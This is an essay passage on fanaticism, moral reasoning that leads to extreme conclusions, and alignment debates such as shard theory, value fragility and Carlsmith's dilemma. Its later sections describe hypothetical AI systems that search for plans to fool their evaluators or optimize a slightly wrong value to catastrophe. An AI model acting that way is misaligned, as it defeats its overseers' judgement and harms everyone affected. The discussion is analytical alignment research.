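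Reporting the harm done by the Great Leap Forward was dangerous. By early 1959 Mao had heard of some of the problems and had begun to slow the programme. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter criticizing it. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign that labelled more than three million people "right opportunists". The programme sped up again. In Xinyang, a prefecture where about one in eight people died, officials posted guards to stop the hungry from leaving and held back 12,000 letters, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng.

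Most estimates of the deaths range from 15 million to 45 million. News of Xinyang reached Beijing in late 1960, and the party then allowed private plots again, took less of the harvest and began to import grain. Other leaders, including Liu Shaoqi, did much of the repair work. Mao accepted the retreat but resented it, and Liu died in custody in 1969 during Mao's next great campaign. Outer limits were mostly what stopped the programme, since the damage had become too large to hide and colleagues pushed for a change. Mao had not intended a famine, but he was so set on another goal, and punished bad news so harshly, that he learned of it far too late.

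### Why there are so few terrorists

The sociologist Charles Kurzman asks why so few Muslims become terrorists when militants have called on more than a billion of them to fight and many share the militants' anger at Western governments. *Facing Hostility from most of World's 1.8 bn Muslims* (Kurzman, 2021) recounts that al-Qaeda originally planned to attack both coasts of the United States in September 2001. It cancelled the West Coast attacks after several recruits dropped out and it could find only 19 trained men willing to die.

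Cimino (2011), reviewing Kurzman's *The Missing Martyrs*, quotes its estimate that global Islamist groups recruited fewer than 1 in 15,000 Muslims over 25 years, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 in the decade after the September 11 attacks. Gallup's surveys from 2001 to 2007 found that 7% of Muslims considered the attacks completely justified. Even if every recruit after 2001 came from that 7%, fewer than 1 in 7,000 people in that group joined. ISIS later attracted more people. Cook and Vale (2018) counted 41,490 foreigners, including women and children, who had gone to Iraq and Syria to join it, or about one for every 43,000 Muslims in the world.

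The newest American figures are also low. Kurzman (2026), in *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025*, counts 159 deaths in the United States since 9/11, compared with 399,067 murders of all kinds, or one death for every 2,500 murders. The yearly number of Muslim Americans involved in violent extremism peaked at 90 in 2015 and fell to 7 by 2020.

Kurzman attributes low recruitment to both inner restraint and external limits. Most Muslims find these groups abhorrent and support elections, which the groups reject. ISIS complained that Muslims preferred to stay safe at home with their families and wealth, which is consistent with other values competing with the cause. But governments also make militants hard to find and dangerous to contact, and attacks in the United States fell sharply after Turkey closed its border with Syria in 2015. Local movements such as the Taliban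 also attract many people who might otherwise have joined a global one. The recruitment rate therefore understates how many people would fight for a cause if joining were easy.

### How people leave

Most of the militants who joined over that quarter-century dropped out, according to Cimino. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) studied 87 autobiographies by former members of terrorist groups. These former members more often said they left because of disappointment with the group's strategy, quarrels with leaders, dull daily tasks or burnout than because they stopped believing in the cause. People who publish memoirs are unusual, and may prefer to remember themselves as disillusioned.

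Devotion to peaceful groups often fades too. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1984) followed about 1,000 people who attended London workshops of the Unification Church, a new religious movement, in 1979. About 10% joined, and only about 4% of the original group were still full-time members two years later.

After the Sri Lankan army defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, the government put captured fighters through rehabilitation with job training, art and counselling. David Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) found that fighters who got the full programme became less extreme over a year than those who got little of it. The researchers attribute this to the fighters finding new ways to feel significant, as their theory predicts. But the fighters were detainees whose side had just lost the war, so some may have said what their captors wanted to hear.

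Former extremists seldom return to violence. Thomas Renard (2020) found that fewer than 5% of 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium went back to it. Prison, police attention and the collapse of their organizations probably helped keep that number low. Kruglanski's claim that the imbalance is hard to sustain still looks broadly right for ordinary members, who suffer for their devotion every day. A leader who gains power, money and admiration from the cause has much less reason to tire of it.

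### When a few people decide the outcome

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extremists have an effect far out of proportion to their small numbers. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and willingness to use any means. (In decision theory, the word refers to letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs settle a choice.) The essay lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten deadliest account for 68% of those deaths, and the essay names fanaticism as a major cause of all but two of the ten, Leopold's Congo and the First World War.

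These classifications are debatable, as the essay acknowledges. Every large atrocity has several causes, and the list leaves out unintended famines, which excludes most deaths in the Great Leap Forward. One reader of the essay objected that confident and seemingly rational worldviews can also be deadly, citing the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966 with Western encouragement. The claim that deaths are concentrated in a few episodes is much better supported than the claim about motives, and it agrees with what Rummel found for governments.

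The essay also estimates, mainly from surveys about violence, that 500 million to 1 billion people of various religions and ideologies hold fanatical views. In its own survey of six countries, 11% to 25% of respondents in each country consistently supported creating a hell to punish evil people forever. Answers to such strange questions are unreliable, and the essay warns against taking them at face value. Kurzman's figures show that people rarely act on violent opinions. But if even a small part of this support is sincere, some people who live moderately hold values that would have horrifying results if these people had the power to act on them.

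The average person is a poor guide to the risk when one person can decide the outcome. Suppose 1% of people would use unlimited power fanatically, and 50 people chosen at random each get enough power to do irreversible harm alone. The chance that at least one of them is a fanatic is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If the harm instead required a majority of the 50 to agree, the chance that fanatics would form that majority is close to zero.

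Fanatics may also be more common among rulers than in the general population. The essay points out that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their fanatical views years before they took power, so power did not create their zeal. It adds that fanatics seem more willing than others to seize power by force. But they also make bad decisions because they reject unwelcome evidence, and their intolerance drives away allies. By the essay's count, fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

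Where fanatics won complete control, their own people rarely removed them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. According to the essay, advanced AI could weaken these limits by giving a small group the power that now requires a state, or by keeping a dictator alive indefinitely. An AI system that carried out orders faithfully would also replace the officials who might have refused them.

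## Does careful moral reflection lead to extreme conclusions?

Violent zealots usually adopt their cause from people they trust. But a careful thinker can also reach an extreme view alone, by starting from moral judgments that nearly everyone shares and looking for the principle behind them. If reflection often leads to extreme views, human values may seem moderate only because few people have worked out what their values imply.

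### From judgments to a principle

Children learn morality mostly from particular cases. A girl hears that it is wrong to hit her brother, kind to share her lunch and unfair to take two turns. Years later she may decide that one simple principle, such as "do whatever makes people happiest overall", explains all these judgments. She can then apply it to questions she never formed a judgment about, such as how many people there should be.

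*Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes this as learning to treat earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar when they showed that Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. A physicist who generalizes wrongly will eventually make a false prediction, but Yudkowsky has argued that nothing comparable corrects a mind that generalizes its values in an odd direction.

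According to Ngo, a person who systematizes her values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, meaning loyalty to her existing values. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much they increase total wellbeing. It replaces many moral intuitions with one, so it appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. Other cases are milder, as when someone extends her concern for her family to strangers. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who wanted to do good in general comes to care mainly about one cause. Systematizing affects some values much more than others, and people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, for example.

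The danger is that many different principles fit the same familiar judgments, so those judgments can't show which principle a person is following. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all favour giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. They agree because people built each system to fit cases like these. Alexander writes that, taken to the extreme, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality would have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and strict rules would make everyone a libertarian. He compares the systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for several stops and then end in different cities.

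Alexander's endpoints are caricatures, and hardly anyone is working towards them. But careful argument has led philosophers who study population to conclusions that are almost as strange.

### How many people should there be?

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each. The totals are 1 trillion and 2 trillion, so a total utilitarian must prefer the second world. Derek Parfit, who made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called it the repugnant conclusion.

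Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because a series of plausible steps also leads to it. The first step adds 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 50 to the 10 billion at 100. The newcomers have good lives and harm nobody, so this seems no worse. The second step puts all 20 billion at 80, which raises the average from 75 and removes the inequality, so it seems better. After 20 rounds of the same two steps, there are about 10 quadrillion people, each with a wellbeing of about 1.2.

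Someone who decides to maximize average wellbeing instead could have to favour creating one person in torment over creating many happy people. Suppose 1,000 people each have a wellbeing of 100, and the only options are to add 1,000 happy people at 90 or one tormented person at −100. Adding the happy people would lower the average to 95, while adding the tormented person would lower it only to 99.8.

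Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers the total view far more plausible than its rivals, which he thinks all face devastating objections. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and more than two dozen other philosophers and economists argued that a theory of population need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be acceptable. So some experts who have thought hard about this conclusion are willing to tolerate it, at least as a claim about which world is better.

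### Betting the Earth

Principles about risk can also lead to extremes. The usual principle is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the largest sum.

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who planned to give most of his money away (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that utilitarians should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the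 new Earth was a real addition and not a planet people would have settled anyway.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Earths if every bet wins | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but only because there is a 1-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing is left. A person who maximizes expected value never has a reason to stop, since playing another round always has a 2% higher expected value than quitting. When Cowen objected that this leads to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

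His answer depends on valuing the second Earth almost as much as the first. Anyone who thinks it would add less than 96% as much value should refuse even one round, because 0.51 × 1.96 is just under 1. Most human wants weaken as people satisfy them, so few people would come close to accepting.

FTX collapsed ten months after the interview, and a judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit with utilitarianism, so his philosophy may have played a part in the fraud. But plenty of people commit fraud without any philosophical motive, and most utilitarians would condemn what he did.

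### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Decision theorists call a general version of this problem fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any value v, some value V is large enough that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no ceiling on value has to accept this, because V only needs to be larger than v/ε. For example, they would have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than a trillion lives to saving one life for certain.

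Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000. She can buy malaria nets and certainly save one life, or she can fund research on an exotic form of matter that might, in the very distant future, support infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the odds of success are 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications.

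*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to find a place to stop. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent, so each looks excellent. After 693 trades the chance has fallen to one half. After 50,000 it is below 1 in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

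Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risk is reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. On a *reckless* theory, it is better to give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something vast enough. On a *timid* theory, it is sometimes permissible to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. On a *non-transitive* theory, each option in a series can be better than the one before even though the last is not better than the first.

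Most people would probably choose timidity, and the natural way to justify it is to cap how valuable an outcome can be. But then the value of extra happy lives can depend on how many there have already been. Whether a donor should take a risk today might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. Recklessness has problems too, such as preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. Even Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found it unclear how to think about infinite values.

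Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind two leading arguments for fanaticism conflict with fanaticism itself, though narrower versions of the arguments survive. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposed that a person must reject an option only if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Taken by itself, a long shot can't beat a sure thing on this test, because the sure thing is more likely to achieve a modest result. But Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argued that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up other very plausible principles.

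### When a bad result counts against the principle

A person who reaches a repugnant conclusion can also reject the principle that led to it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people justify general rules and particular judgments together, changing a rule when it produces a result they can't accept and a judgment when it breaks a rule they won't give up. John Rawls applied this method to ethics and called its goal reflective equilibrium. Eric Schwitzgebel takes this attitude to the devil's trades in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He regards decision theory as a tool that people did without for most of history and can stop using when it gives bad results.

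This protection works only if the person trusts her sense that a result is bad, and philosophers have argued against trusting it. Wilkinson points out that people have terrible intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. If people barely notice that difference, their horror at a 1-in-10^100 gamble may be only weak evidence against taking it.

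Evolutionary debunking arguments go further by challenging people's reasons for trusting some of their moral judgments. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill to make her believe it. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it gave people moral feelings that helped them reproduce, whether or not those feelings were correct. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use such an argument against self-interest but not against impartial concern for everyone. Someone who accepts their argument loses some of the judgments that would have limited an impartial principle.

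Dale and Saad also describe a limit on this process, which is another form of Ngo's conservatism. When an argument would overturn a large part of what a person believes, she may reasonably conclude that the argument contains a mistake, even if she can't find the mistake.

Doubt about which moral theory is right can also restrain a person, but only if she handles the doubt in the right way. Suppose she is 99% confident in ordinary morality, which favours action A over action B by 50 points. She gives 1% to a severe theory that scores A at −10,000 and B at −1,000. If she weights each theory's scores by her confidence in it, A gains 49.5 points (0.99 × 50) from ordinary morality and B gains 90 (0.01 × 9,000) from the severe theory, so she chooses B because of a theory she thinks is almost certainly wrong. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares several rules for such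 choices and finds that taking the median score instead of the average avoids this problem completely. Beckstead and Thomas found a related problem with a popular way of averaging over theories, under which a person who gives any credence to recklessness has to become reckless herself.

Dale and Saad prefer to treat moral theories like parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to the person's confidence in each. The severe theory would have one seat in a hundred, so its representative could bargain over the issues most important under that theory but could not dictate the outcome.

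Moral pluralists avoid the problem earlier, by refusing to reduce morality to one principle. In 1930 W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming others, and denied that any formula ranks them. A pluralist can turn down the 51% bet simply because it risks killing everyone. She doesn't let a high score on one value make up for disaster on another, just as Simon's job seeker rejects a job with almost no free time however well it pays. Critics reply that pluralists often can't say what to do when two duties conflict, which is why many people want a single principle.

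### Do people live by their conclusions?

Accepting an argument does not always change what a person does. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) reports a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight issues, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some issues, the researchers could also check what people did. Ethicists had somewhat stricter views than the others, but they did not behave significantly better on any issue, according to *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel 2011), the first report of the study.

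Ethicists differed from other professors much more in their views on eating meat than in their behaviour. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the other professors. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. The repeat also found that ethicists generally behaved no better, although they did report eating less meat.

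These surveys compare different people, so they can't show how reflection changes any one of them. Perhaps some ethicists would have behaved worse without it. An experiment can test the effect of reflection more directly. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a short video and had a 50-minute discussion. According to Scientific American, the researchers then examined anonymized records of campus meal card purchases without the students' knowledge. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

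In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers extended the work to 730 students. According to Faunalytics' summary, 34% of those who answered a later questionnaire said they would avoid factory-farmed meat, but 32% of these students' larger dining-hall purchases still contained meat. The figure was 47% for students who made no such promise and 53% for students outside the class. The students who promised may have eaten less meat to begin with, so the class may not explain all of the difference.

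A good argument can therefore change behaviour, but the changes in these studies were small. Habit, taste and convenience still influenced people after the argument had persuaded them. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he spent six months trying to give up meat by deciding meal by meal, and made no progress until he adopted a flat rule. Such resistance makes people less consistent, but also less likely to act on an extreme conclusion that is wrong. It would offer less protection against someone who could give an order once and have others carry it out.

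### Would people agree in the end?

Carlsmith separates two claims. The first is that people whose minds differ slightly would end up with different values even after careful thought. The second, value fragility, is that slightly different values lead to very different worlds once someone optimizes hard for each of them. Either could be true without the other. Everyone might reach the same values on reflection, even though optimizing hard for a slightly wrong version of them would be ruinous, or people might never agree but still be happy to live in each other's ideal worlds.

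Nobody has seen people reflect under ideal conditions, so the evidence on the first claim is indirect. Professional philosophers have not converged. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, about 32% leaned towards theories based on duties, 31% towards those based on consequences and 37% towards those based on virtue. But almost every moral tradition now condemns slavery, which many once accepted, although wars and economic change helped produce that agreement. Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would converge a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

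Pairs of values that fit value fragility are easy to find. Classical utilitarians count both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure a painful disease. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty so that it contained no suffering.

Other pairs of values don't diverge like this. A person who wants one beautiful cathedral to exist will be content in a world that someone else has filled with cathedrals. And if people care even a little about whether others get what they want, each can leave room for the rest. Carlsmith suspects that many people would make a fairly good world by other people's standards, which matters for whether the value fragility argument applies to other humans as well as machines. Extremal Goodhart, the main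 formal argument for fragility, doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be, or how hard someone must optimize, before the outcomes diverge.

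## Do human values prove that learned values can be trusted with power?

Extremal Goodhart predicts trouble when someone optimizes hard for a slightly wrong value. Most people's values are surely wrong in some way, yet most people don't ruin the things they care about. The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think this is an important clue. Their 2022 shard theory, an account of how values form in the brain, implies that a learned value can work well without being exactly right. If so, people are proof that crude training can produce a mind that reliably cares about something. Critics doubt that we can learn much from this about minds with far more power.

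### Minds that already care about diamonds

AI safety researchers have long discussed how to write a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it is easier to define than happiness, since it consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. The problem still proved very hard. For example, if the program's theory of physics changed, its definition of an atom might no longer apply. Turner pointed out that many people already care about diamonds. Some series of events in each person's brain led them to care, so an explanation must exist, whereas nobody knows whether a workable diamond-maximizing program is possible.

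Turner compares people to "protein computers" made by an alien species that solved the alignment problem long ago. The species trained them with crude rewards, such as a circuit that fires when a sensor detects sugar. In this thought experiment, an alien visitor can't remember the details of the training, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers, some of which share your values. Any sensible researcher would make studying them a priority.

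This argument proves less than the phrase "existence proof" suggests, because people are examples of learned values only at human levels of power. Turner wants to understand the mechanism behind human values so that engineers can use it, and doesn't claim that whatever works for people will work for something much smarter. Defenders of this approach add that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that carry a hundred tons. But engineers worked out those principles and tested them on larger and larger machines, which nobody has done for human values.

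The conditions in which human values form may also matter. One critic noted that people grow up among others of roughly equal power, and would not trust someone who had held all the power since birth and learned to end every conflict by destroying the other side. Another argued that people learn to cooperate because others reward them for it, which works partly because people aren't very good at fooling one another. Defenders reply that some people, such as vegans, care deeply about beings much weaker than themselves. This shows that such concern is possible, but vegans are rare.

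### How crude rewards build a value

Turner and Pope start from the premise that genes can't directly tie rewards to learned concepts. A child learns from experience what candy is, and nobody can predict which of her brain cells will come to represent it, so her genes can't contain an instruction such as "reward thoughts of candy". They can build something simpler, such as a circuit that releases a reward when her tongue detects sugar.

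The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it. If she saw a sweet and grabbed it, she becomes more likely to grab the next one. If she asked her father for it, she becomes more likely to ask again. After tens of thousands of such events, she has a large collection of mental habits to do with candy, which Turner and Pope call a shard. It influences her decisions in situations that trigger it and has little effect in others. Turner gives three examples of the thousands of small rules that might make up a candy shard:

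- If she sees candy, she reaches for it.
- If she is hungry, her blood sugar is low and a half-formed plan could lead to candy, she works out how to get some.
- If she hears the word "candy" while hungry, her mouth waters.

If the rule about her mouth watering disappeared, she would still like candy, buy it and share it with friends. The same would be true if the other rules needed slightly more or less hunger to trigger them. The enchanted broom's program was much more sensitive to mistakes, since leaving the wet floor out of its score was enough to flood the workshop. But some changes to a shard do matter. If flowers replaced candy in all these rules, she would eat flowers when hungry.

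One objection is that genes seem to shape values more directly than a sugar sensor could. Twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replies that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although evolution is very unlikely to have hard-coded algebra, and suggests that genes adjust how parts of the brain learn. This is plausible, but it means the same experiences could produce different values in a different kind of learner. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies the brain, traces human kindness to innate social rewards, which an AI system would lack unless someone built them in.

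### Values that steer the search

Turner contrasts two boys whose mother wants them to take school seriously. One cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would *rate* as hard work, which gives him a reason to look for flaws in her judgment. If she finds the gym teacher attractive and overrates any plan that involves him, the boy will come up with such plans. To make this boy study, she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. The boy who cares about working hard may misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that would mislead him.

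The number of plans considered also matters. Suppose one plan in a million would completely fool whoever judges it. Someone who considers three plans at random has a 0.0003% chance of finding one. A search through ten million plans has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and will select it if it scores highest. A milder version of this problem, called the optimizer's curse, affects every choice among uncertain options, because the option that looks best is often one the chooser has overrated. Turner accepts that people can't avoid it entirely. He might pass over a good research project because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect that mistake to kill him.

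People also decide what to think about and which situations to enter, and their values influence those decisions. Turner describes a man who is generally kind but becomes abusive towards his wife whenever they stay at a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he can refuse to go there. His good values can therefore prevent the abuse even if they wouldn't restrain him once he was in the house.

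Turner and Pope explain in a similar way why most people avoid heroin. A woman who has never taken it judges the idea of trying it by what she cares about now. She expects that she would neglect her children, lose her job and come to want the drug more than anything else, so the idea looks terrible to her however good heroin would feel. By contrast, someone who wanted as much reward as possible, from any source, should be eager to try it.

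This is a good explanation of why people don't pursue reward for its own sake, but it applies only when they see the danger coming. A patient who takes prescribed opioids for back pain never considers a plan to become addicted. Once the drug has rewarded her a few times, her values have begun to change, and she judges the next dose by those changed values. A food company's search for an irresistible recipe also bypasses her judgment, because she can't see it happening.

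### Does the evaluator come back?

Byrnes doubts that values and evaluators are so different. An evaluator might consist of a billion remembered patterns, each with a grade, and score a new plan by averaging the grades of the patterns it resembles. Losing a few patterns would hardly affect the result. So a value that still works after losing a few of its many small parts could also be an evaluator.

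Byrnes adds that whether a plan exploits a loophole depends on whose goal we judge it by. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI system that values diamonds as the *system* understands them. If the programmer understands diamonds differently, a plan that is clever by the system's standards may exploit a loophole by the programmer's. This conflict still exists when we describe only the system's own values, but it is harder to see.

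Turner replied that his wording had been unclear and that he doesn't object to a mind that grades plans. He does this himself when he picks the most enjoyable of five ways to spend a day with his brother. It would be a problem if his only goal were to find the plan he would *rate* as most enjoyable, because he would then have a reason to seek out plans that distorted his ratings. This clears up the confusion about grading, but the programmer still has to give the system the right value.

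Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, focuses on that difficulty. A capable AI system is useful because its plans are far better than random ones, so there must be a strong process for selecting among possible plans. The system may trick an evaluator that selects them, and if it selects them using its own values, those may differ slightly from what its designers wanted. Shah imagines a boy who learned to value challenging work instead of doing well at school, and who takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, trainers who meant to reward a system for making diamonds might teach it to value pretty, transparent rocks, and it might then fill the universe with quartz.

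Shah also finds little comfort in the fact that people usually compare only two or three plans. The calculation above used random plans, but some process in a person's mind has already picked these few out of an enormous number of possibilities, and their safety depends on how that process works.

Turner answered that the term "strong selection" is too vague, because it leaves out whether a mind is actively looking for errors to exploit. He also argued that having different values does not make someone an adversary. For example, a child who likes mocha is not searching for drinks that will disappoint a parent who likes latte. Shah replied that he had never claimed values must be perfect, and that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either. He was unsure which approach would fail more gracefully.

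The two also disagreed about an example. Turner sketched a program that starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time and accepts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary optimizer with an evaluator inside it. Turner replied that a system rewarded for making diamonds would learn to think of ways to make diamonds, not ways to fool its own judgment, but he admitted that he could not define the distinction in general. He also expects that strengthening a value could sometimes change behaviour suddenly, and he considers this a key source of danger.

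Another critic argued that people can turn a learned habit into an explicit goal. In his example, a hard-working schoolboy spends a pandemic on a tropical island with his grandmother, who never disciplines him. Nothing there triggers his old habits, but he can still notice that he values hard work, make it his aim and plan around distractions. This ability is very useful in unfamiliar situations, but it turns the value into a target, which can then go wrong as targets do. A kind person does something similar if she reduces her kindness to utilitarianism and follows it wherever it leads. Few people go that far, so Turner's account describes most human behaviour fairly well. The critic expects a superintelligent AI system to complete the process.

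### How different is too different?

Shah's objection is worrying only if a slightly wrong value can do great harm. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* explains that Yudkowsky's main examples of value fragility each leave out one dimension of what people care about. A powerful AI system with no concept of boredom might produce an endlessly repetitive future, and one that did not care about consciousness might create a busy world that nobody experienced. The article calls for a formal understanding of when such losses occur.

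Katja Grace objects that these are rather special ways for values to be "slightly" different. To see why this matters, suppose Ann wants to divide 100 units of resources between friendship and art, and values the result at √(friendship × art), so that each is worthless to her without the other. She would split the resources equally, for a value of 50. Now suppose Ben divides them instead. He also wants both but weights them differently, and he divides the resources in proportion to his weights, which is the best split by his standards.

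| Ben's weight on art | Spent on friendship | Spent on art | Value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Ann loses only 2% of the value if Ben cares a little less about art than she does, but she loses everything if he doesn't care about it at all. The percentages would be the same with a million times the resources, so extreme optimization doesn't always magnify small differences. However, the example assumes that Ann and Ben agree on what art is. If Ben counted any printed pattern as art, he might fill the world with wallpaper and leave Ann with nothing she valued.

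Grace has also compared values to faces. Image generators have learned from examples to produce convincing faces, even though faces are complicated and a picture of one without a nose looks dreadful. But making a typical face is probably easier than making the most face-like image possible. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He suspects that recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible.

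Turner, reviewing Grace's argument, wrote that the debate was confused because fragility measures sensitivity. It depends on which values we start with, how we change them and what happens afterwards. Values might survive a small change in weights but not the loss of a dimension, or they might be safe when power is shared equally but not when a single ruler holds it.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people. If slight differences in values are fatal under extreme optimization, most humans are a mortal danger to one another, since no two people have exactly the same values. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation, outcomes that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly everything of value. Even utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might want slightly different kinds of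 pleasure and regard one another's ideal universes as worthless. By the same reasoning, a person could not even trust her future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values a little.

The argument about AI, as usually stated, covers differences in values of any size. If slight differences between humans are not fatal, the argument is missing something. Anyone who thinks that humans are safe with one another but not with AI systems has to explain what protects humans from one another.

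Carlsmith acknowledges the obvious reply that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another. Humans share genes, a brain design and much of their upbringing. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the argument from any difference to large differences, and nobody knows how large a difference would be fatal. Similar minds can also have conflicting aims. Two complete egoists may think in exactly the same way and still want different things, because each wants pleasure for themselves.

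A third option is to accept that humans would be dangerous too and conclude that no human should hold such power either. The arguments about AI concern a mind that can rearrange entire galaxies and that nobody can correct. Carlsmith points out that this is a very high standard of trust, which people have never had to meet. They live together partly because they share some values, but also because laws, rivals and other limits mean they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. He does think many people would do far better than a machine that cared only about paperclips.

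This option seems the most convincing of the three because it doesn't require human values to be either very fragile or very safe. It also fits the record of rulers, whose personal qualities mattered most where external limits on their power were weakest. But it makes human moderation less reassuring about AI, since that moderation may come more from people limiting one another than from any one person's values.

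*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever happens. This argument has a similar problem, because humans may be able to bring about a good future only together, while each limits the others. A single human-like AI system without rivals would then be no safer than a single human in the same position. The post also says that nobody has yet worked out how to program good social motives.

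A balance of power does not guarantee a good outcome either. Many AI systems could keep one another in check without caring about people, who would then need some power of their own to protect themselves. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that similar reasoning would make ordinary population growth a threat. Every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet the reader doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better for him than one of 8 billion. This is a good answer to the view that different values are dangerous in themselves, but babies start out powerless and grow up among people who can restrain them. The reader accepted that AI systems might be much more dangerous if they were warlike or united against humans.

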